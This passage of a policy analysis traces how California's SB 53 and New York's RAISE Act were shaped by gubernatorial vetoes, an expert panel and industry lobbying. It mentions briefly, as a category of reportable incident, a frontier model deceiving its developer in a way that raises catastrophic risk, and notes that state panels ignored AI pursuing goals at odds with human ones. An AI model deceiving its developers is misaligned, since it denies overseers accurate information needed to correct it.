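A year after faulting SB 1047 for ignoring critical decisions, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which dealt with such decisions in employment. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, and required them to tell workers and job applicants in writing when they used AI in employment decisions. In his message of 13 October 2025, quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Newsom shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "overly broad restrictions" that did not directly address misuse. He also thought the bill duplicated existing regulation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

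NetChoice had made a similar argument about misuse when it opposed SB 1047, but Newsom did not adopt it then. His positions on the two bills can be consistent, since he may want rules on important uses of AI and still think a particular bill covers too many of them. But people drafting such bills would have learned little from his 2024 message about what he would sign.

In September 2026 he signed a successor, SB 947, which again bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. According to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), the bill gives employees a right to know if AI was used to fire or discipline them. That is narrower than the notice in SB 7, which covered job applicants as well as workers and applied to employment decisions in general. The narrowing suggests his complaint about breadth was at least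 partly sincere.

Union pressure is another possible explanation for the signature. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, celebrated SB 947 and three other workplace bills in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the unions got most of what they wanted. Newsom vetoed some AI and privacy bills that year, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), but his signature on SB 947 is the better test of the reasons he gave in 2025.

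Newsom gave a different kind of reason for vetoing AB 1064, a 2025 bill to make companion chatbots safer for children. He wrote that California could not prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether", according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). The trade association TechNet had run advertisements urging the public to ask for a veto, saying the bill would harm innovation and students. He instead signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to make certain disclosures and have protocols for preventing self-harm, according to JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Because he chose a milder law on the same subject, his stated reason reflects a real policy choice, but it doesn't show whether TechNet's campaign influenced that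 choice.

SB 771 would have made social media platforms liable for algorithms that relayed content violating civil rights laws. Newsom called it "premature" in his 2025 veto message, saying the state should first find out whether its existing laws were enough. The U.S. Chamber had proposed nearly the same rule to Youngkin. The Chamber's letter concerned a different state and subject, so the similarity is better evidence of a common political argument than of lobbying. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) counts six major technology bills that Newsom vetoed that year.

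| Bill | Reason for the veto | Who had argued it | Did a later law meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Ignored smaller models | Not the main industry opponents, who wanted less coverage | No. SB 53 also concentrates on large developers |
| SB 1047 | Ignored how systems are used | LeCun and Ng, and in part NetChoice | Not through SB 53, though other laws cover particular uses |
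| SB 1047 | Lacked an empirical analysis | Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar case | Largely. SB 53 drew on an expert report |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Existing laws were available, and small firms would suffer | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | None found |
| SB 7 (2025) | Too broad, duplicative and not aimed at misuse | NetChoice had made the point about misuse against SB 1047 | Partly. SB 947 has a narrower notice duty |
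| AB 1064 (2025) | Would keep children from using AI tools | TechNet also warned of harm to students | Yes. SB 243 regulates chatbots without a general ban |
| SB 771 (2025) | Premature until the state had checked existing laws | U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same argument in Virginia | None found |

### Connecticut's veto threats

A governor can also stop a bill by threatening a veto, publicly or privately, without writing a veto message. Legislative leaders then have to decide whether to spend limited debate time on a bill that will probably fail, and members may not want to cast a difficult vote for nothing. The bill's author can offer amendments, but has to guess which ones would be enough unless the governor's staff say so. If the leaders give up, the official record shows only that the bill never reached a vote.

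Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut effectively killed SB 2 in 2024 by threatening to veto it, Pluribus News reported. The Senate had passed the bill, but the House did not vote on it. SB 2 was a broad automated-decision bill, similar to the one that Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, also a Democrat, reluctantly signed that spring. Lamont said publicly that he didn't want Connecticut to go first and didn't want fifty states to write their own rules.

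Colorado soon enacted its law, so Connecticut would no longer be going first. In 2025 Connecticut's Senate passed a new version of the bill, but Lamont still objected and the House again didn't vote. His fear of going first can't explain this second failure, but his fear of conflicting state laws might, as might concern about the state's economy. Connecticut enacted a general AI law in 2026, which includes a pilot programme for independent evaluators.

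Two years of threats probably influenced what legislators were willing to propose, but their effect is hard to measure. Comparing the 2024 bill with the 2026 law could overstate Lamont's influence, because legislators may have made some of the changes in his favour in response to Colorado's experience or to changes in AI itself.

A veto threat gives a bill's author time to respond, which an unexpected veto does not. Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not offered its criticisms of SB 1047 while he could still amend the bill. Newsom gave the public a fuller explanation than Lamont did but, if Wiener is right, gave the bill's author less chance to act on it.

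### Real reasons or cover

Newsom rejected the industry's claims about theoretical harms and federal control, even though repeating them would have pleased opponents more. This is good evidence that he had views of his own. He also signed 17 other AI bills in 2024, according to the law firm Linklaters, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks and disclosure of training data. Signing them fits his stated preference for laws against specific risks, but it is weaker evidence that he was willing to defy technology companies, because they usually find narrow laws easier to accept.

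The timing of Newsom's objections favours the other reading. August 2024, when Wiener was accepting amendments from Anthropic and others, was a natural time for Newsom's staff to ask for wider coverage or a different threshold, but Wiener said they didn't. Wiener also thought Newsom contradicted himself in the veto message by saying that the bill went too far and not far enough. The two objections would be consistent if, for instance, Newsom wanted lighter rules on more models, but he didn't propose that in the message and SB 53 doesn't do it.

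Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade association Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto. He told Pluribus News that Newsom watched the whole state economy and regarded technology as its "crown jewel". Kovacevich was lobbying against the bill and had reason to sound confident, but he was right, and he based his prediction on Newsom's concern for the economy rather than on any flaw in the bill's text. After the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the industry's power. The pressure continued in 2025. PYMNTS noted that Texas and other states were courting AI companies when Newsom vetoed AB 1064, and that OpenAI's chief executive had promised not to leave California.

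Newsom began his 2024 veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He opened his 2026 order on kill switches and auditors with nearly the same figure. The industry's importance to the state hadn't changed much, so it can't by itself explain why he rejected shutdown requirements in 2024 and sought them in 2026. It may have mattered more in 2024 because the dangers seemed remote and a veto carried less political risk.

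Of Newsom's reasons, the complaint that the bill left out smaller models looks most like a pretext, because it supported a stricter bill and he later signed a law that also left them out. His demand for better evidence was probably sincere, but it doesn't explain why he didn't sign SB 1047 and let the state revise it later. Economic caution is the most likely reason his doubts led him to veto the bill. Youngkin openly named jobs and investment as reasons for his veto.

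Even a reason that a governor first gave as a pretext can constrain later decisions. Newsom had told the public that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California might have to act alone. After that, he would have found it awkward to veto a milder bill that required those protocols, especially one based on advice from experts he had chosen.

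## The expert panel and California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom had requested the group's advice, so he would find it awkward to ignore, and both sides had a reason to quote it. An open letter from scientists, by contrast, competes with every other letter for a legislator's attention.

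*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. None was listed as working for a company, although Li had opposed SB 1047 and had a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Some authors also had a professional stake in particular policies. The panel's main evidence that AI companies were secretive was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had helped to create it. Other authors had already urged the federal government to collect reports of AI accidents, and the panel gave California similar advice. Their expertise was a good reason to appoint them, but other experts might have favoured different remedies.

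### What the panel counted as evidence

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. The panel relied on an international scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio instead of producing a forecast. The review had found some evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress.

The panel argued for a broader definition of evidence. Medical regulators can often wait for randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is much less mature. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also counted simulations, historical cases and attempts to make AI systems misbehave as evidence. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do. This answered opponents of SB 1047 who had dismissed the dangers it addressed as theoretical.

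The panel added that a law can produce missing evidence. If developers have to publish their safety tests and report accidents, legislators will know more when they consider stricter rules. The panel drew a comparison with tobacco and oil companies, which had internal research on smoking and climate change that the public lacked.

This reasoning favours disclosure over restrictions, at least at first, so it suited a governor who wanted to act without alarming AI companies. But publishing a risk doesn't reduce it, and the panel accepted that transparency is often insufficient. It called for outsiders to check companies' claims, an approach it described as "trust but verify".

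The panel's report also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, with most of it coming from AI companies' own documents. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out the need for them.

### The draft and the public comments

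The panel published a draft on 18 March 2025. Its 24 named reviewers included Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. The panel then received more than 60 public comments, with academia, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter of them.

The revisions changed the emphasis more than the direction. The panel added a discussion of whether mandatory disclosure might violate companies' free speech rights, and considered protecting whistleblowers who were not employees. It put more stress on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that serious warnings would not get lost among trivial ones. It also strengthened its criticism of using training compute alone to decide which models a law covers, an issue on which commenters had disagreed.

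Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair, because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily. The panel kept the comparison, but wrote in the final version that it did not mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives. The panel summarised the comments without naming the commenters, so there is no way to calculate how often industry got the changes it wanted.

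### From the report to the July bill

Wiener's SB 53 had already passed the Senate 37 to 0 when the final report appeared on 17 June. At that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. On 8 July, Wiener added requirements for published safety protocols and incident reports. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as the third sponsor.

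The July text borrowed heavily from the panel. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested three questions about any threshold: how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how hard the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The bill required the attorney general to consider the same three points, in the same order, when redefining which developers it covered. Its requirement to disclose how much access outside testers had, and whether they were independent, was also close to the panel's wording. These specific matches are much stronger evidence of influence than similar aims would be.

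The panel had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public disclosure as key ways to increase transparency. The bill's findings repeated that sentence but left out third-party evaluations, probably because Wiener's text didn't require audits at that point.

On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, with Wiener's agreement, added yearly audits to the bill. Staff justified the audits largely by citing the panel's argument for independent assessment. They set the start date at 2030 because commenters on the panel's draft had warned that few qualified auditors existed. The committee also required developers to report an imminent threat within 24 hours and to disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to have that ability.

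The committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure staff took from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Staff justified the change by quoting the panel's doubts about relying on compute. But the panel had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms can build powerful models. Elsewhere, it had accepted that a revenue exemption could be appropriate to protect startups.

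| What the panel favoured | SB 53 after the July hearing | Final text, 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of safety practices | A protocol described "in specific detail" | A more general description of the developer's approach |
| Publication of safety test results, with details of outside testing | Full results, and any limits on outside testers | Summaries, and the extent of outside testers' involvement |
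| Incident reports, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users | Reports to the attorney general within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat was imminent | The same deadlines, but the 15-day reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and cover fewer incidents |
| Whistleblower protection for more than reports of illegal acts | Protection for employees, contractors and some advisers | Protection only for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
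| Third-party risk assessment | Yearly audits from 2030 | No required audits |
| Legal protection for independent safety researchers | None | None |
| Thresholds that officials can update | The attorney general could redefine who was covered | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |

SB 53 also left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, a measure the panel had not recommended. A developer that publishes a safety framework, follows it and reports incidents honestly does not face a fine under SB 53, even if its model causes a disaster, though other laws may still apply. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that courts could use the published policies to judge what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

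### What disappeared by September

The legislature weakened SB 53 on 29 August, when the bill came off the Assembly's suspense file, and again by 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes for a hearing on 11 September and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The legislature dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. It also barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

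A few changes made the bill stricter. The definition of a catastrophe now required more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from more than 100. The July amendments would have left out frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but these developers now had to report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

The most disputed change concerned stolen models. The July version of the bill required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. An AI safety expert told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft calls for an immediate report to prevent catastrophic harm. The newspaper concluded that the law was no longer an early warning system, which is a slight overstatement because developers must still report a model that deceives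 them in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The panel's advice could support either version. It had praised near-miss reporting systems in other industries, but had also recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms.

### What the trade associations asked for

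The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations sent Wiener detailed requests on 12 July. Their requests can be compared with the September text in the same way as Anthropic's requests on SB 1047.

| Request in July | Result by 5 September |
|---|---|
| Regulate by a model's risk, not the developer's size | Refused |
| Stop the attorney general from redefining who is covered | Granted |
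| Simplify and narrow the definitions of risk | Partly |
| Require less detail in published protocols | Granted |
| Stop classing contractors as employees | Granted |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow more flexibility in the 15-day deadline | Partly, by letting developers amend a report |
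| Exclude models that others have modified from the original developer's duties | Refused |
| Accept existing model cards in place of a new report | Granted |
| Allow companies to redact more kinds of information | Refused |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Refused |
| Penalise only material failures | Refused |

The associations won four requests, partly won three and lost five, which gives an attainment ratio of 46% if a partial win counts as half.

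That figure probably understates what industry gained. The associations wrote their letter before the committee added audits and before the bill specified any fines, so they could not ask the legislature to remove the audits or reduce the fines. They had also suggested protecting contractors under a different legal label, but the legislature went further and removed contractors' protection altogether. Without audits, insiders were the most likely source of evidence that a company had broken its promises, so removing that protection mattered more than it would have in July.

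It isn't clear who requested the largest cuts. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The outlet's article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the committee's file contains letters strongly opposing the early whistleblower provisions. But the committee withheld any direct correspondence with Wiener or his staff under an exemption in the state's open records law. The committee's own explanation is therefore the best evidence that industry pressure caused the cuts, though it doesn't name the company or association responsible for each one.

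### Who supported the bill

In July the committee's register listed 40 supporters, two opponents and four groups that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. By September it listed 56 supporters, five opponents and the same four conditional opponents. The support figure is slightly inflated because three entries appear to be versions of Encode's name. One supporter, the University of California, stood to host CalCompute. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

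The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill throughout. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that detailed safety plans would burden startups. It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the July text did not contain. The objection may have carried over from an earlier draft or from SB 1047.

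The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless amended. The Chamber of Commerce quoted Newsom's earlier complaint that small models could be as dangerous as large ones, along with the panel's remarks on company size. This was a clever argument to make to Newsom, but it is hard to reconcile with the coalition's requests for narrower definitions and fewer disclosures. The coalition also warned legislators that its members disagreed on some points and that the bill could give some members a competitive advantage.

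On 8 September Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The final bill was close to what the company had wanted in 2024. Besides the longer reporting deadline, it left contractors out of the whistleblower rules. Before any harm occurred, companies could be fined only for failures such as not publishing a safety plan, not following it or lying about it. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices it and many other frontier companies already followed, and would stop rivals from reducing safety disclosures to compete.

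Anthropic (2025) also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and regulators to have the power to update the rules. The late amendments had just weakened the bill on both points, so Anthropic is unlikely to have pushed for those changes. It did not ask for the audits to be restored. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to state filings cited by the Public Press.

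OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither register. When Wiener added the safety reports in July, TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* described all three as more resistant than Anthropic. In September, TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* quoted a Meta spokesman calling SB 53 "a step in that direction", meaning towards balanced regulation. OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard, according to a news summary by AllMind. The final text partly met this preference by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, but nothing public shows that OpenAI requested the clause. Google's position is known mainly from its trade associations. All three companies benefited from the lower fines and the removal of the audits, whether or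 not they had lobbied for either.

Newsom signed the bill in late September. In his January 2026 State of the State address, he called it "a template for the nation".

### Panels in other states

California's panel was unusual, partly because nearly all its authors were academics. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from AI committees in 18 states. For California they used a 2023 report on generative AI, not the panel's report on frontier models. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from academia and only three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google.

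Across the 18 states, the reports gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks. None discussed the possibility that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones, while 48% of the research documents the study used for comparison did. Only 16% of the reports covered cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because they chose the research documents for their focus on risk.

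The study doesn't show that industry participants caused this emphasis. Eleven of the reports gave economic growth as a reason for setting up the committee, so many of these committees would probably have focused on benefits anyway. But whoever appoints a panel decides whose evidence legislators will read, and a governor can choose company representatives as easily as scientists. Even in California, industry sent at least a quarter of the comments on the draft.

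### Why SB 53 passed when SB 1047 failed

The panel changed what the two sides argued about. In 2024, NetChoice and others had disputed whether the dangers were real. A year later, the Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 53 departed from the panel's findings. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as enacting the advice of experts Newsom had convened. To veto it, Newsom would have had to reject that advice or explain how the bill had misused it.

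The legislature still removed the provisions that companies disliked most: the audits, the attorney general's power to update the bill's scope, and the protection for contractors. The panel had argued for third-party assessment and for thresholds that officials could update, and had discussed protecting contractors. But it had not endorsed any bill, so Wiener could not claim that it had insisted on these provisions.

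The milder text better explains the weaker opposition. SB 53 did not require companies to take reasonable care or to be able to shut down their models, and it did not ban the release of dangerous models. Its maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation was at least $10 million. Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047's proposed regulator, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after Wiener weakened it, but its final version still regulated how companies built and released their models, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe what they do and keep their commitments.

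The politics had changed as well. President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, so California was no longer acting alone. More developers had written safety policies, so having to publish one was less of a burden. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, endorsed SB 53, whereas Y Combinator had organised startup founders against SB 1047. The effect of these changes is hard to separate from that of SB 53's milder text, because Meta and Ralston might still have opposed a bill as strict as SB 1047 in 2025.

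Wiener said Newsom's office had kept its criticisms of SB 1047 to itself. The office did take part in the late negotiations over SB 53, so Newsom's staff had a chance to remove anything he would not sign.

SB 53 probably passed mainly because its text was weaker. The panel had more effect on the bill's contents than on its passage. Wiener could have proposed a smaller version of SB 1047, based on liability and a specialist regulator, but he wrote a disclosure law that followed the panel's reasoning and often its wording. The audit requirement added in July was a test of whether the same reasoning could win support for a stricter rule, and it was removed less than two months later.

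## Rewriting New York's RAISE Act after it had passed

Newsom's staff negotiated over SB 53 before California's legislature held its final votes. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained a much larger rewrite of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after both houses had passed it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, Democrats like Hochul, sponsored the bill. It passed on 12 June 2025, with a near-unanimous Senate vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Six months later, the two sponsors agreed to replace almost all of it.

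### What the bill lost before the vote

Legislators had already softened the bill once. In *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores told Transformer that he had shown leading AI companies a draft in the autumn of 2024 and another that December. Some replied in detail. He said venture capital groups in California chose not to propose edits and later paid to fight the bill.

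In a memo introducing the bill, Bores wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Only the safety plan and incident disclosure requirements were still in the bill at the final vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

As late as 3 June, the bill required a yearly independent audit and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The text of 10 June, which became the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped both provisions. The dates come from BillTrack50's *NY S06953*. Bores's office said that New York labour law already provided most of the whistleblower protections.

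The same revision made it harder to blame a developer for harm from other people's misuse. The New York State Senate's earlier text required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The passed text required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, and that the misuse be foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

Nothing public shows who asked for these changes. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, sent legislative leaders a letter against the bill on 10 June, the date of the final version. The letter probably came too late to cause the cuts, though the group's members could have complained earlier.

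### From June to March

Lawmakers then held the bill until Hochul's office asked for it, as they usually do with contentious bills. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives a precedent from 2023, when the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June and Hochul requested it on 22 December, then vetoed it. The delay to the RAISE Act gave New York a law it could copy, because SB 53 was unfinished in June but had been enacted by the time Hochul acted.

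Governor Hochul's office took up the bill in the second week of December and returned a marked-up copy on Tuesday the 9th. Two people who had read the copy told Issie Lapowsky, a journalist writing for Transformer, that Hochul had replaced the whole text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, her ten days to act on the bill, not counting Sundays, began the day she returned the copy. Bores and Gounardes therefore had until 20 December to reach a deal.

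One of Lapowsky's sources described the governor's position as "Take it or leave it", and MultiState reported that the alternative was a veto. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the two sides seemed stuck for a while because Hochul treated her draft as a best offer and the legislators couldn't accept it. The legislators then won back several provisions, and on 19 December Hochul signed the bill as it had passed, in return for a promise to replace it.

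Gounardes and Bores introduced the replacement, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, on 6 January 2026. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it was signed. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that if the amendments weren't finished by then, legislators were "not doing our jobs correctly". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to the final act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

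The stricter original seems to have been formally in force for about a week, though this probably made no practical difference. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, had already said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that he doubted anybody in state government was treating the March start date as real. The amendments moved the start to 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect.

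### The passed and amended texts

The amending law repealed the original provisions and replaced them with new ones more than twice as long. The Public Press found that the provisions New York took from California matched California's wording by about 95%.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in 2026 | Amended text compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Same |
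| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Must publish basic information and report incidents | Same |
| Smaller models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | Same |
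| Size of a catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same |
| Reportable incidents | Events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Same |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Stricter than SB 53's usual 15 days |
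| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Same for a first violation, stricter for repeats |
| Safety plan | Testing described "in detail" | All parts described "in detail" | Slightly stricter |
| State supervision | Existing agencies | New office that can make rules | Stricter |
| Registration and fees | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs | Stricter |
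| Whistleblowers | No protection | No protection | Weaker |

The removal of the release ban was the biggest loss for the bill's supporters. The passed text defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for training and testing, so the ban would also have applied to a dangerous model that was never released to the public. Under the amended law, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own safety framework. The developer could be fined for releasing a dangerous model if its framework rules that out, but if the framework is vaguer, the act does not prevent the release.

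The rewrite cut fines by 90%. In the New York State Senate's version, the new text lists the main fines only for large developers, although smaller ones have duties too. It also no longer mentions injunctions, which the attorney general could have sought under the passed bill. An injunction to withdraw a model might have worried a rich company more than a $10 million fine.

The sponsors presented the 72-hour deadline as a victory, and it was one. Hochul's draft had given companies 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The final text starts the clock as soon as a developer reasonably believes one has happened. (Some press reports said that Hochul had lengthened the deadline, but it is 72 hours in both the passed and the amended texts.)

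But the final text also narrowed what counts as an incident. If criminals stole the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon, the passed bill would have given the developer 72 hours to tell the state, because the theft itself was evidence of increased risk. Under the amended law, the theft isn't a "critical safety incident" until someone is hurt, so neither the 72-hour nor the 24-hour deadline applies. Gounardes had written the original clause to close this gap in California's law. A model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk is the only one of the four kinds of reportable incident that doesn't require harm first. New York therefore gets reports faster than California does, but mostly about events that are already public or soon will be.

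The original definition was also flawed, because it covered any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" and set no minimum increase. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that even a very small increase might have counted. Companies might have sent the state many trivial reports to be safe. Legislators could have fixed that by setting a minimum, without waiting for injuries.

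The change in who is covered matters most for companies with plenty of investment but little revenue. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. If it trains a large enough model, it will have to publish basic information and report incidents, but it won't need a safety framework until its revenue passes $500 million.

Removing the rule on imitation mattered less than the bill's supporters suggested. The rule concerned knowledge distillation, in which developers train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. According to Lapowsky, legislators wanted to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly used the technique. "They just let China off the hook," one source said of Hochul's draft. But the passed bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a company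 making distilled models for $5 million each would have had to make about 20 before the bill covered it.

The new office could be the most important addition. It sits in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and which Borgia called one of the country's most "ambitious and aggressive technology regulators". Under the bill as passed, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division would have received documents, but neither would have gained the power to write rules. The new office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements. It might use that power to learn about stolen weights sooner, but it would have a weaker case for restoring the release ban, which legislators deliberately removed.

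Other gains were minor. Atleson thought that companies' safety frameworks might look no different without the words "in detail".

### Hochul's explanation

In her signing message, Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She said she had agreed "certain clarifications" with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists safety frameworks with standardised criteria, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office. Developers could also explain in an incident report what they didn't know about a model that someone else had modified.

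Her complaint about vagueness was fair, because the passed bill required developers to use "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" and defined neither phrase. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, a sympathetic expert, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". The amended text lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, so a company can at least tell whether it has left one out.

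But vagueness doesn't explain the other changes. Fines of $10 million and $1 million are equally specific. Computing costs are arguably harder to measure than revenue, but the passed bill defined them in detail, using published market prices. The 72-hour deadline wasn't a clarification either, because the passed bill already had it and Hochul's draft had removed it.

Hochul said in her press release that the law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). That would explain why she copied California's revenue threshold and definitions along with everything else.

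### Who asked for what

Most organised opponents wanted no law at all. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill, which the Chamber of Progress wrote lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". Both signed a joint letter to lawmakers with CCIA, the startup group Engine, the Business Software Alliance and others. In the letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, the groups recommended industry best practices, more safety research and the enforcement of existing laws.

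The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture firms including Andreessen Horowitz, circulated a memo in June opposing the RAISE Act and similar bills, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The coalition said it supported regulating "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that these bills went far beyond that.

The AI Alliance (2025) focused on open models, arguing that the bill would effectively block their release in New York and make developers liable for uses they couldn't control. The objection about blocked releases had some merit because of the bill's release ban, since a developer can't recall an open model that proves dangerous. The liability objection was weaker by the time the letter went out, because the bill then covered another person's misuse only if the developer could have foreseen and reasonably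 prevented it.

AI companies and startups that expected some law to pass instead suggested making the bill more like SB 53, Axios reported, and their lobbyists argued that companies needed uniform state rules. They can't have asked for this before the autumn, when SB 53 took its final form. By contrast, Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources.

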